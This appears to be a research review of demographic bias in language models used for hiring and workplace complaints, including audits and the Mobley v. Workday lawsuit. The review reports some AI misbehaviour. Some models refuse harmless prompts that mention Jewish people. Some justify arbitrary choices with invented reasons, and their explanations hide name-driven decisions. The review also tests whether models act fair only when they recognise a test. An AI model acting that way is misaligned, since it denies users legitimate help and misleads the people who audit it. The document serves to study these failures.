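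Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found signs that it does spread. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. An earlier Llama model refused to respond when a user wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish. Across 21 open models, refusal habits were more alike within a developer's model family than between families. This suggests that post-training shapes them, although the difference was not statistically significant.

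Other results fit the correction theory less well. Luna declined the Black male professor much less often than it declined Black reporters in general, although all of these descriptions contained the word "Black". A rule against using race should apply equally to a professor and a pupil. A stereotype that Black children are less reliable than Black professors would produce this difference, but so would a rule that also covers age, and some of the explanations did mention age. It is also puzzling that Luna declined Indigenous reporters so often if the cause was a safeguard that the explanations almost never mention.

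Both causes may be at work in the same model, since alignment can hide a learned association without removing it. Sun and colleagues took the internal numbers that Llama 3 8B produced for "black" and "white" in a prompt explicitly about race, and inserted them into the word association task. The share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Recognising race therefore made that model less biased, whereas it seems to have led Luna to ignore Black reporters.

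Arnold and colleagues tested only finished commercial models, so their correction theory remains a good guess. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after alignment. If the base model ignored Black reporters as often as the aligned version did, later training could not be the cause. The theory would be much stronger if only the aligned version ignored them.

### From chips to complaints

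The urn game has no human results yet, but a related experiment in India does. In *Learning in the Household* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026), 400 married couples guessed how many red balls an urn contained. Each spouse drew some of the balls and could share the results, and the couple split any winnings equally. Husbands gave their wives' draws 46% less weight than their own, while wives weighted both roughly equally.

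Husbands discounted their wives' draws even more, by 83%, when the experimenter passed the draws on directly, so they can't have been worried that their wives were lying or had misremembered. Evidently, people can neglect information because of who gathered it, even when they have no reason to doubt it. A model may likewise ignore a report without judging the reporter dishonest.

Unlike a report about a chip, a workplace complaint usually contains dates, names and perhaps emails, so a reader can check parts of it without relying on the complainant's character. In the urn game, the model had only the reported colour and the reporter's remark that they weren't sure how much it meant. A complaint also rarely identifies its writer as "a Black participant". A name or dialect would be a more common cue, and models can respond to these differently from an explicit label.

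Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested models on real complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that suggested different ages, regions, levels of education and social classes, with instructions to keep every fact. Three systems, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, then chose among no action, a non-monetary remedy and a monetary one.

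On 1,000 complaints held back for the final test, those written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies. Groups differed by at most half a percentage point in how often they received money. The prompt gave a base rate of only 2.6% for money, so half a point matters more than it would for a common outcome. Still, changing the relevant facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changing the style.

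Individual decisions were less stable than the group averages. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Priest attributes most of the variation in one system to things like the exact paraphrase and the order of the options. The urn game showed similar randomness, in that a model might or might not use a report from the same kind of reporter. Priest's complaints did not state anyone's race, so they don't test the trigger that mattered most for Luna. The results do suggest that detailed facts can greatly reduce the influence of impressions of the writer.

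A model may influence an investigation without judging credibility. Cochrane, Netherton and colleagues (2026) write in *HR Internal Investigations 2026* that employers can use AI for tasks such as summarising evidence, preparing chronologies and taking notes at interviews. SHRM's *The Human Oversight Imperative* recommends leaving credibility judgments to people, on the advice of a software founder whose product organises evidence for investigators. This would not fully remove the risk, because an investigator might not notice if a summary left out one witness's account. In the urn game, by contrast, ignoring a report was visible because the model had to write down 0.5. Arnold and colleagues did not test summaries, so it is an open question whether models omit some people's accounts more often than others'.

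The successful remedy would also be difficult to reproduce at work. It relied on twelve reports from the same person, with definite confirmation of whether each was true. An employee may complain only once in a career, and the investigation may never establish what happened. An employer could instead use the outcomes of past complaints as feedback. But if investigators had wrongly dismissed complaints from one group, the records would list those complaints as false, and a model scored against them would learn to distrust that group.

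## Hiring audits: applications that differ only in group cues

Researchers have run few experiments on how models handle workplace complaints but many on job applications, which are easy to copy and alter. Economists used altered applications to test employers long before language models existed. In a correspondence audit, they send employers fictitious applications that differ in a cue to group membership, usually the name, and count the replies. For the best-known audit, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with distinctively white names, such as Emily, received 50% more callbacks than applicants with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found that Black names lowered the contact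 rate by 2.1 percentage points.

An employer would notice two copies of the same résumé, but a model can judge each copy in a separate session with no memory of the other. Even when only the name differs, it can suggest social class as well as race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites evidence that people find a name less distinctive of a racial group when highly educated mothers in that group often choose it. Very distinctive Black names may therefore also suggest a poorer background.

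### Penalties in some audits, advantages in others

Several audits published in 2024 found that models penalised minority applicants. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) examined over two million emails that models wrote to tell applicants whether they had got a job. The models tended to favour white applicants. In one example, Llama 2 accepted an applicant named Brody and rejected one named Shanika. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises two more audits from that period. In one, which used 42 prompt templates, Black women received the least advantageous advice. In the other, which used 750,000 prompts about hiring and pay, models favoured names that suggest white women.

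Other audits found the opposite pattern or a mixed one. Alex Tamkin and colleagues found in 2023 that a model favoured women and minorities across a wide range of decisions. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024, final version 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT scored résumés with randomly chosen names on a scale of 0 to 100. According to a review by Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), the experiment used about 361,000 résumés, and the model scored women higher and Black men lower. The review also mentions an audit by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, in which models assessing applicants for teaching jobs moderately favoured women and minorities.

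One possible explanation is that the models changed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same audit on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built pairs of identical applicants for about 6,000 real job adverts, giving one a Black name and the other a white name, and had each model answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5 said yes to just the white applicant in 953 pairs and to just the Black applicant in 443, out of 24,024:

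gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%

That is close to the gap Kline and colleagues found among human recruiters. None of the later models significantly favoured white names, and nine of them significantly favoured Black names. These are the results for five of the models, in percentage points:

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
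| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias and then, in OpenAI's case, removed it. This is plausible, but their only model from 2023 is GPT-3.5, so the "before" half of the comparison depends on that one model. GPT-3.5 had also already gone through human feedback training, so if later training explains the reversal, developers must have changed the content of that training.

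### Disclosing a disability

Names may be a special case, because developers know that auditors check them. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tested a different cue, the disability question on many US employers' application forms. Five small models were each given three versions of one candidate. One disclosed a disability, one stated that the candidate had none, and one declined to answer. The prompt described the candidates as similarly qualified and told the model to choose one.

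In each of the 16 occupations, all five models chose the candidate without a disability most often. Mistral 7B's explanation for one such choice was based on the assumptions that the man had built a career "without needing accommodations" and would be more adaptable and confident. These assumptions are about competence and don't suggest that disabled people are dishonest.

The forced choice probably enlarged the effect, since it can exaggerate a slight preference. The prompt probably did too, because it quoted the definition on employers' forms, which describes a disability as a condition that substantially limits major life activities. That wording is realistic, but it means the model reads about limitations just before it chooses.

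The same models often favoured other marginalised groups. When Kamruzzaman and Kim had them choose between a man and a woman who had both disclosed a disability, four of the five models clearly preferred the woman. Mistral's explanations mentioned diversity. A model can apparently treat one label as a benefit to the employer and another as a drawback.

### Five recent models and three kinds of question

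These audits use different models, names, jobs and questions, so it is hard to say why their results disagree. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested one possible explanation, the format of the question. Earlier in 2026, Martin Lukk had reported that models dividing charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some minority applicants when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran examined whether the same reversal happens in hiring, consumer lending and medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care).

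They took 12 fictitious cases in each field from a public test set by Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*. They put 40 names on every case, five for each combination of gender and four racial or ethnic groups. Two open models (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5) and three closed ones (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) then judged the cases in three formats:

- a priority rating from 1 to 5
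- a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to shortlist the applicant or approve the credit
- a ranking of four applicants, with ties allowed.

The whole study took 40,726 requests. The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance, covering Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones and women against men, for each format in each field. None of the 36 survived the correction for multiple tests. These are some of the differences between Black and white names, where a positive number favours Black names:

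| Test | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Lending, rating | +0.045 points | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Triage, rating | +0.003 points | −0.015 to 0.021 |
| Hiring, shortlisting | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Hiring, ranking | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to 0.060 |

The first two intervals exclude zero, so the correction matters here. With 36 tests, chance alone would produce about two significant results. The correction sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th one with 0.05 × *k*/36. The limit for the smallest is about 0.0014, and the lending interval implies a *p*-value of about 0.002, slightly above that limit.

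The ratings may well contain a small advantage for Black names. The measured advantage was 0.047 points, equivalent to rating one Black applicant in 21 one point higher. Four of the five models rated Black names higher. When the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, the advantage for Black names in those two fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

The lending result also differs from Lerman and Dover's. Their models mostly lent men about $5,000 more than women, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no gender difference that survived correction. But Vohra and Ravikiran's models only rated and approved applications, and a model could approve everyone at the same rate and still offer some people less money.

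### What the null result can exclude

A test can miss a bias because it is too weak. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this partly by adding artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but these estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The method would therefore have detected a large bias, but Lukk's ranking effects were smaller than the disparities it reliably detected.

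Better evidence comes from equivalence tests, which reverse the usual logic. The researcher first names a difference large enough to matter, called the margin, then checks whether the data rule out anything that large. Vohra and Ravikiran used the sizes of Lukk's effects as margins, which were 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking positions. The test asks whether a 90% interval around the estimate lies entirely within the margin:

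estimate ± 1.645 × standard error

For the hiring rankings, the interval is 0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027, or −0.036 to 0.052. All of it is within 0.067 of zero, so the data exclude a difference as large as Lukk's in either direction. The interval for the hiring ratings also fell within its margin, but more narrowly, with an upper limit of 0.084 against a margin of 0.090.

The first round of hiring rankings was too imprecise to pass. Vohra and Ravikiran collected more rankings after seeing that result, and they reported the new data separately from the planned tests. They did not collect more lending or triage rankings, where the smallest differences they could reliably detect were 0.132 positions for lending and 0.232 for triage. A penalty as large as Lukk's could have gone unnoticed there.

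A rerun of Lukk's own charity appeals on the five models produced both effects in the original direction, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The reversal may depend on something in those appeals, and perhaps partly on Lukk's format, which did not allow ties.

### List order and recognisable tests

The order of the applications affected the rankings about as much as any name did. Models placed the first applicant on the list 0.11 positions higher on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, though the data don't establish which effect is larger. Researchers can cancel the order effect by shuffling the list, but an employer who always submits applicants in the same order would give the same people the advantage every time.

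Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. In some of the rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four copies of one application with names from four racial groups, and the models ranked all four equal every time. The models also tied every set of copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties do not show whether the models treat racial groups fairly or only do so when they recognise a test.

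To make the test more informative, the researchers disguised the comparison by giving the four people applications of different quality, and they balanced the groups across many such sets. Then, in a new session, they showed each model the request it had been given and asked it to describe the purpose. The models described 89% of the obvious sets as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised sets and none of the single applications. If these answers are a good guide, the null results can't be explained by models recognizing that they were being tested for bias.

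Measuring recognition is difficult, however. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, the models chose the fairness test for 70% of the disguised sets. They also chose it for 74% of similar sets in which all the names came from the same group, so the list evidently suggested the answer.

Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly produced a false finding, because their schedule accidentally gave Black names weaker applications than white names. Under one reworded version of the instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. Under the original wording, the applications given to Black names had averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for those given to white names. With the same applications in both groups, the effect of the new wording was −0.01.

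Morla and colleagues describe another mistake, which they found in their own earlier draft. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest average scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt, and the gap between groups was about 2.4 times as large. Almost all of this apparently serious disparity came from comparing six numbers with two. For normally distributed scores, the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two.

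The corrected analysis, which covers four models and 7,909 decisions, found a small effect in hiring, where white men's names scored lowest. The effect was at most about a third of the standard deviation of repeated answers to the same prompt.

### Adding a company and a culture

Vohra and Ravikiran used very short prompts, but an employer's prompt would usually include more context. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this matters. They gave models real IT résumés and had them decide whether to interview the candidates. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With little other context, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points. They then added Meta's name, a location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in Mistral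 Small 24B grew from about 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates.

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models explained their reasoning first, but returned when they were instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The bias favoured Black and female candidates wherever it emerged, and it remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

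The models' explanations would not have alerted an employer to the bias. In one setting, changing the name reversed Claude's decision on 63 résumés, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then found the directions in the open models' internal activations that distinguish Black from white and male from female. They moved every activation to the midpoint along those directions while the models ran, and the gaps fell below 2.5 points. This is good evidence that the models' internal representations of race and gender helped cause the gaps. It doesn't show which stage of training linked those representations to hiring.

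*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advert led models to favour non-white candidates, while language about "cultural fit" led them to favour white candidates. The prompts in that study included an explicit demographic label. Nobody has yet combined Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised comparisons with realistic company details, so their null result may not hold for an employer's longer prompt.

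### Other cues and other outcomes

A real application contains many cues besides a name. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying the name, title, pronouns, memberships and a few adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five older models all estimated higher salaries for the men's versions, by an average of 0.98% to 2.82%.

The adjectives explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and the advantage for women in several other audits. In a smaller test on four of the models, male-coded wording raised the estimate every time. When the wording stayed the same, a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models when the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, and in only one when they acted as a senior expert. The outcome measured also matters, because an employer can invite a woman to an interview and still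 offer her less.

An audit that varies only names can miss bias based on where applicants studied. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Arabic and Latino names did not significantly change applicants' scores, which averaged about 7.5. Degrees from less prestigious universities lowered scores by 0.185 points, and degrees from universities in developing countries lowered them by 0.126. Names also don't capture dialect, which lowered hireability ratings in Törnberg's test.

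Real applications also differ because people have had unequal opportunities. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed the names from about 10,000 real applications before nine language models scored them. GPT-4o scored 65.9% of Black applicants, 68.5% of White applicants and 76.6% of Asian applicants high enough to pass. The adverse impact ratio for Black applicants (their pass rate divided by the highest group's) was 0.86. The applicants had different qualifications, so these gaps don't show that the model responded to race. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing hiring model that did better in their test.

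Names can affect how a model judges individual applicants even when an audit finds no average gap between groups. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under different names. The facts in the summaries hardly changed, but the sentence evaluating the candidate's fit for the job sometimes did. These changes did not consistently favour any group, and they made later hiring decisions less stable, so an applicant could lose an interview because of their name.

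### Whether models can leave a tie alone

If two applicants are equally qualified, a fair answer is to choose neither. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether models do this. They wrote résumés for real job adverts and made some candidates better by adding one to three relevant qualifications. Other pairs had the same qualifications in different words, plus a cue to race and gender. The model could choose either candidate or abstain. These are the results for software engineers, as percentages:

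| Model | Chose the better candidate | Wrongly abstained | Abstained between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97 | 3 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 94 | 4 | 98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96 | 4 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72 | 26 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 12 | 18 |

An audit needs both pairs of equal candidates and pairs in which one candidate is clearly better. Gemma was excellent at finding the better candidate but picked a winner in most ties. Llama 3.3 almost always abstained when candidates were equal, but it also abstained in about a quarter of the cases where one was clearly better. An audit that used only equal candidates would have made Llama 3.3 look as good as GPT-5.

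Models generally abstained less often when an award or membership stated the candidate's group than when only a name suggested it. Some models justified an arbitrary choice with an invented reason, such as better formatting. With explicit cues, the models wrongly preferred a white man in 14% of the relevant pairs of equally qualified candidates, and candidates from the other groups in 24% on average. When Castleman and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the models generally chose white men least often, though GPT-5's choices were nearly even.

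Models forced to choose between candidates don't always disfavour marginalised groups. They favoured white candidates for executive posts in Bai and colleagues' study, but favoured Black candidates and women here.

### Hiring scores and judgments of trustworthiness

Most of these audits measured whether a model would recommend an applicant for an interview, a job or a certain salary. That recommendation depends on the applicant's skill and experience, what the employer seems to want, and perhaps some estimate of the applicant's honesty. A higher score for a Black applicant could reflect greater trust, or a learned habit of avoiding decisions that look discriminatory. The audits of hiring scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because none asked the model whether it believed what the applicant had written.

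Törnberg did ask about character directly in his test with first names. The models read short introductions and answered separate questions about each person, including whether the person was hireable and whether the person was self-disciplined. The table shows how much a minority name changed the share of "yes" answers compared with a white name, in percentage points averaged over 19 models.

| Question | Arab names | Asian names | Black names | Hispanic names |
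|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +7.6 | +3.0 | +3.1 | −0.1 |
| Self-disciplined | −2.6 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −2.8 |

Models rated people with Black names as more hireable but less self-disciplined. The lower self-discipline ratings appeared in 18 of the 19 models and were significant in seven. Self-discipline affects whether someone finishes what they agreed to do, so it is closer to reliability than to honesty. An employer who checked only the hiring scores would have concluded that the models favoured these applicants.

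The answers about trustworthiness were much less consistent. The only significant penalty was 6 points, for Hispanic names in one model, and the average penalty for those names across all the models was only 1.7 points. Törnberg lists no significant results for whether the person was credible. However, he used introductions rather than job applications. A typical one described someone who enjoyed quiet moments at home and liked routine, which gives a model hardly any reason to trust or distrust that person.

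A better test would put the same unverified claim, such as a prize or a large sales figure, on identical résumés with different names, and have the model either accept the claim or ask for proof. Morla and colleagues' test set has a similar condition, in which the model may request one more piece of information before deciding, and researchers can compare how often it does so for each group. A request could reflect distrust of the applicant or an incomplete file, so the test would have to record exactly what the model asked to check.

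## Mobley v. Workday: how automated judgments reach workplace decisions

Most hiring audits use invented or altered applications, so nobody loses a job because of the result, but the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* concerns real applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His résumé lists a 1995 finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, so a reader or a program could infer his race and rough age. Employers use Workday's software to collect and sort applications. From 2017, Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it, and he says every application failed.

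The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises Mobley's allegations. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there. Some employers also set personality tests, and he argues that people with depression or anxiety do worse on them. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

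### The rulings so far

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral excludes one group much more than another, regardless of intent. A plaintiff who claims disparate impact has to identify the practice, show a significant disparity and show that the practice caused it.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him file a more detailed one. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed but dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because the complaint contained no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate.

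Workday argued that laws against discrimination by employers don't apply to a software vendor. Lin disagreed in the 2024 order because those laws also cover an employer's "agents", and a company can become one by taking over a task such as rejecting applicants. The maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by birth date would not be liable, since the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing. Lin also described a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who didn't know this would have no intent to discriminate, so if the vendor were exempt too, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

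In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can choose to join. She rejected Workday's objection that the group might include hundreds of millions of people (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Workday had pointed out that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue.

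In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On 22 June she refused to dismiss claims under California's employment discrimination law, although some plaintiffs live in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, which was a sufficient connection to the state. Lin also let one woman pursue her claim that the software penalised signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed another woman's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

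Workday told HR Dive that "the claims in the suit are false". It says that its customers control hiring, that its tools consider only job qualifications, and that it tests the tools for harm to protected groups.

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent classes of applicants, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). A hearing is set for 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. In 2024 Lin had to assume the facts in the complaint were true, and the standard for the 2025 order was not much stricter.

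### What 100 rejections can show

Mobley's run of rejections was enough to get his claim past the first stage, but it is weak evidence of why he was rejected. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, fewer than one person in 2,000 would fail 100 times in a row, but chances vary widely between people and jobs. Someone with a 2% chance per application has a 13% chance of 100 straight failures (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). People who get an offer also tend to stop applying, so those who reach 100 applications are mostly people with poor odds, for whatever reason.

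The rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but not AI in particular, since an employer can set a simple rule that rejects anyone without a required licence.

On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the class request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' own expert declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

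That comparison weakens the claim that the software explains most of the rejections. But it couldn't reveal a moderate effect, because most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence. A much better test would compare the scores of similarly qualified applicants from different groups. Workday has told the court that, with a customer's consent, it can look up the score one of its features gave an applicant. Comparing age groups would still be a problem, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include age.

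### Whether the disputed tools use language models

The dispute covers three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and reports a result from "strong" to "low". Spotlight grades how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new vacancy.

Workday's release note *Wednesday, 5th August* (2026) describes a new option for Spotlight in which a large language model checks a résumé against each requirement separately. Customers who don't opt in keep the older grading method. Mobley sued more than three years before this release, so the new option can't have caused the rejections that led to his lawsuit.

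It is less clear how the other two features work. Workday says its Skills Match score is based on the similarity of skills, which a program could measure with a language model, word embeddings or a plain list of matching terms. Neither the 2024 order nor the 2025 order establishes that a language model was involved.

The complaint alleges that Workday's tools were trained on data about employers' existing staff and so favoured applicants who resembled them, which Workday disputes. A tool could do this without learning any stereotypes from books or websites, so even a complete victory for Mobley would not show that stereotypes in text caused anyone's rejection.

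Workday's safeguards are also hard to judge from outside. In *Responsible AI with HiredScore*, Workday says it keeps demographic data out of the grading and removes features that correlate with it. HiredScore is the product line that includes Spotlight. Removing every correlate is difficult, as Gonen and Goldberg found with word embeddings, and may be even harder with a language model that reads résumés. The new version of Spotlight uses a candidate's education, languages and work history, all of which can correlate with race, nationality or age.

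An outside firm, Secretariat, examined Spotlight at Workday's request and found no evidence of disparate impact. According to Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, the analysis covered six months of applications for Workday's own jobs in the New York area, in the five job profiles with the most applicants. The result is modest evidence in favour of the older grading method only, since the data end in February 2026, before the language model was introduced. The analysis compared applicants by gender and race, so it does not address the age and disability claims.

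### How a small gap grows at a cut-off

The new Spotlight still illustrates how a stereotype could reach a decision. A program first turns the résumé into a structured profile. The language model then judges whether the profile meets each requirement. Candidates who meet all the basic requirements get an A or B, and the rest get a C or D. A recruiter sees the grade and a short explanation, then decides whom to interview.

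Stereotypes can most easily affect judgments about vague requirements. Whether someone has five years' experience is fairly easy to check, but whether someone "communicates professionally" is a matter of impression, and the models in Törnberg's test gave African American English far lower marks for professional tone. One doubtful answer on a basic requirement could move an applicant from a B to a C. Nobody has published evidence that stereotypes affect Spotlight's grades in this way.

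The usual measure of disparities in selection is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

The same bias can pass or fail this test depending on how many people the employer selects. Suppose that two groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and that a biased model lowers every score in group B by 0.2 standard deviations. If the cut-off is *t* standard deviations above group A's average, then

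ratio = *P*(*Z* > *t* + 0.2) / *P*(*Z* > *t*)

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. When half of group A passes, *t* is 0, and the share of group B that passes is *P*(*Z* > 0.2), or 42.1%. The ratio is 0.421/0.5 = 0.84. A higher cut-off makes it worse:

| Group A selected | Cut-off *t* | Group B selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 14.9% | 0.74 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 3.3% | 0.65 |
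| 1% | 2.33 | 0.6% | 0.58 |

The ratio falls because a normal curve gets steeper, relative to its height, further from the middle. With the same software, an employer that interviews half its applicants would pass the four-fifths test, but one that interviews 5% would clearly fail.

A shift of 0.2 standard deviations is larger than any that the best recent audit, by Vohra and Ravikiran, found for names. The largest demographic difference in its rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, which would give a ratio of about 0.90 between the groups' selection rates when 5% of applicants are selected. But an employer's longer prompt, or a cue such as dialect, might produce a bigger shift.

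Small employers would have trouble noticing even the larger gap. With 100 applicants in each group and a 5% cut-off, they would expect to select five people from group A and about three from group B, a difference that chance often produces. They would need roughly 1,000 applicants per group to have a better-than-even chance of finding a statistically significant gap of this size.

### Whether human reviewers correct the model

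Workday stresses that people make the final decision. But a reviewer who sees only the shortlist can do little for the people missing from it. If the reviewer treats everyone on the list equally, a ratio of 0.65 at the cut-off is still 0.65 among those hired.

A reviewer who sees all the applicants could do better, but experiments suggest that many people follow the software. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI system. Participants given no advice or unbiased advice chose white and minority candidates at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were swayed even though they thought the advice was poor or unimportant.

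The study's design made it easy to agree with the system. The white and minority candidates being compared were equally qualified, so following the system never meant choosing a worse one. Participants also had no stake in how the new employee turned out. A recruiter who has to work with that person might disagree with the system more often, or might be too busy to question it. Taking an implicit association test beforehand reduced the problem but didn't solve it, making participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype.

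The form of the advice may matter more than a warning about bias. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to decide whether a man in a mental health crisis needed medical help or the police. Their decisions were unbiased without advice. When a deliberately biased language model recommended what to do, both groups sent the police more often to African American and Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the same model flagged a risk of violence without recommending a response.

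A Spotlight grade falls between the two. It describes how well a person matches a vacancy, but a D beside a name also implies that the applicant is a poor choice. Workday and the plaintiffs have argued over whether such results count as recommendations, and Lin thought a "low" score could count as one.

People don't copy every kind of model equally. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) had people pick candidates from short biographies with help from different text classifiers. Some classifiers reduced the gender bias in people's choices and others increased it. A company therefore can't determine a tool's effect by testing it alone, or assume that a human reviewer makes it safe. The experiments concern recommendations about people, and none tests whether an investigator notices that a model has ignored what somebody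 reported.

### Trust decisions after hiring

Trust usually matters more once someone has the job. A recruiter mainly wants to know whether an applicant can do the work, while a manager has to decide who may handle cash, whose account of an argument to believe, and who can work without supervision. Researchers have tested language models much less on these decisions than on hiring.

Existing research comes closest to performance reviews. Lerman and Dover found little demographic effect when models rated a senior manager, but written reviews can differ in ways that ratings don't show. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) examined reference letters that ChatGPT and another model wrote for men and women. ChatGPT was more likely to use nouns such as "expert" and "integrity" for men, and "beauty" and "delight" for women. Integrity is one of the three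 parts of trustworthiness, so if a manager drafts reviews this way, women's reviews could rarely mention their honesty. However, the models are old, and a manager would normally supply facts about the person's work.

A misconduct complaint raises the question of trust most directly, because an investigator has to judge whether the complainant is telling the truth and why they came forward. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, studied judgments of motive. In their scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place, and either stays silent or reports it. Models and people then rated the doctor's motives on a six-point scale.

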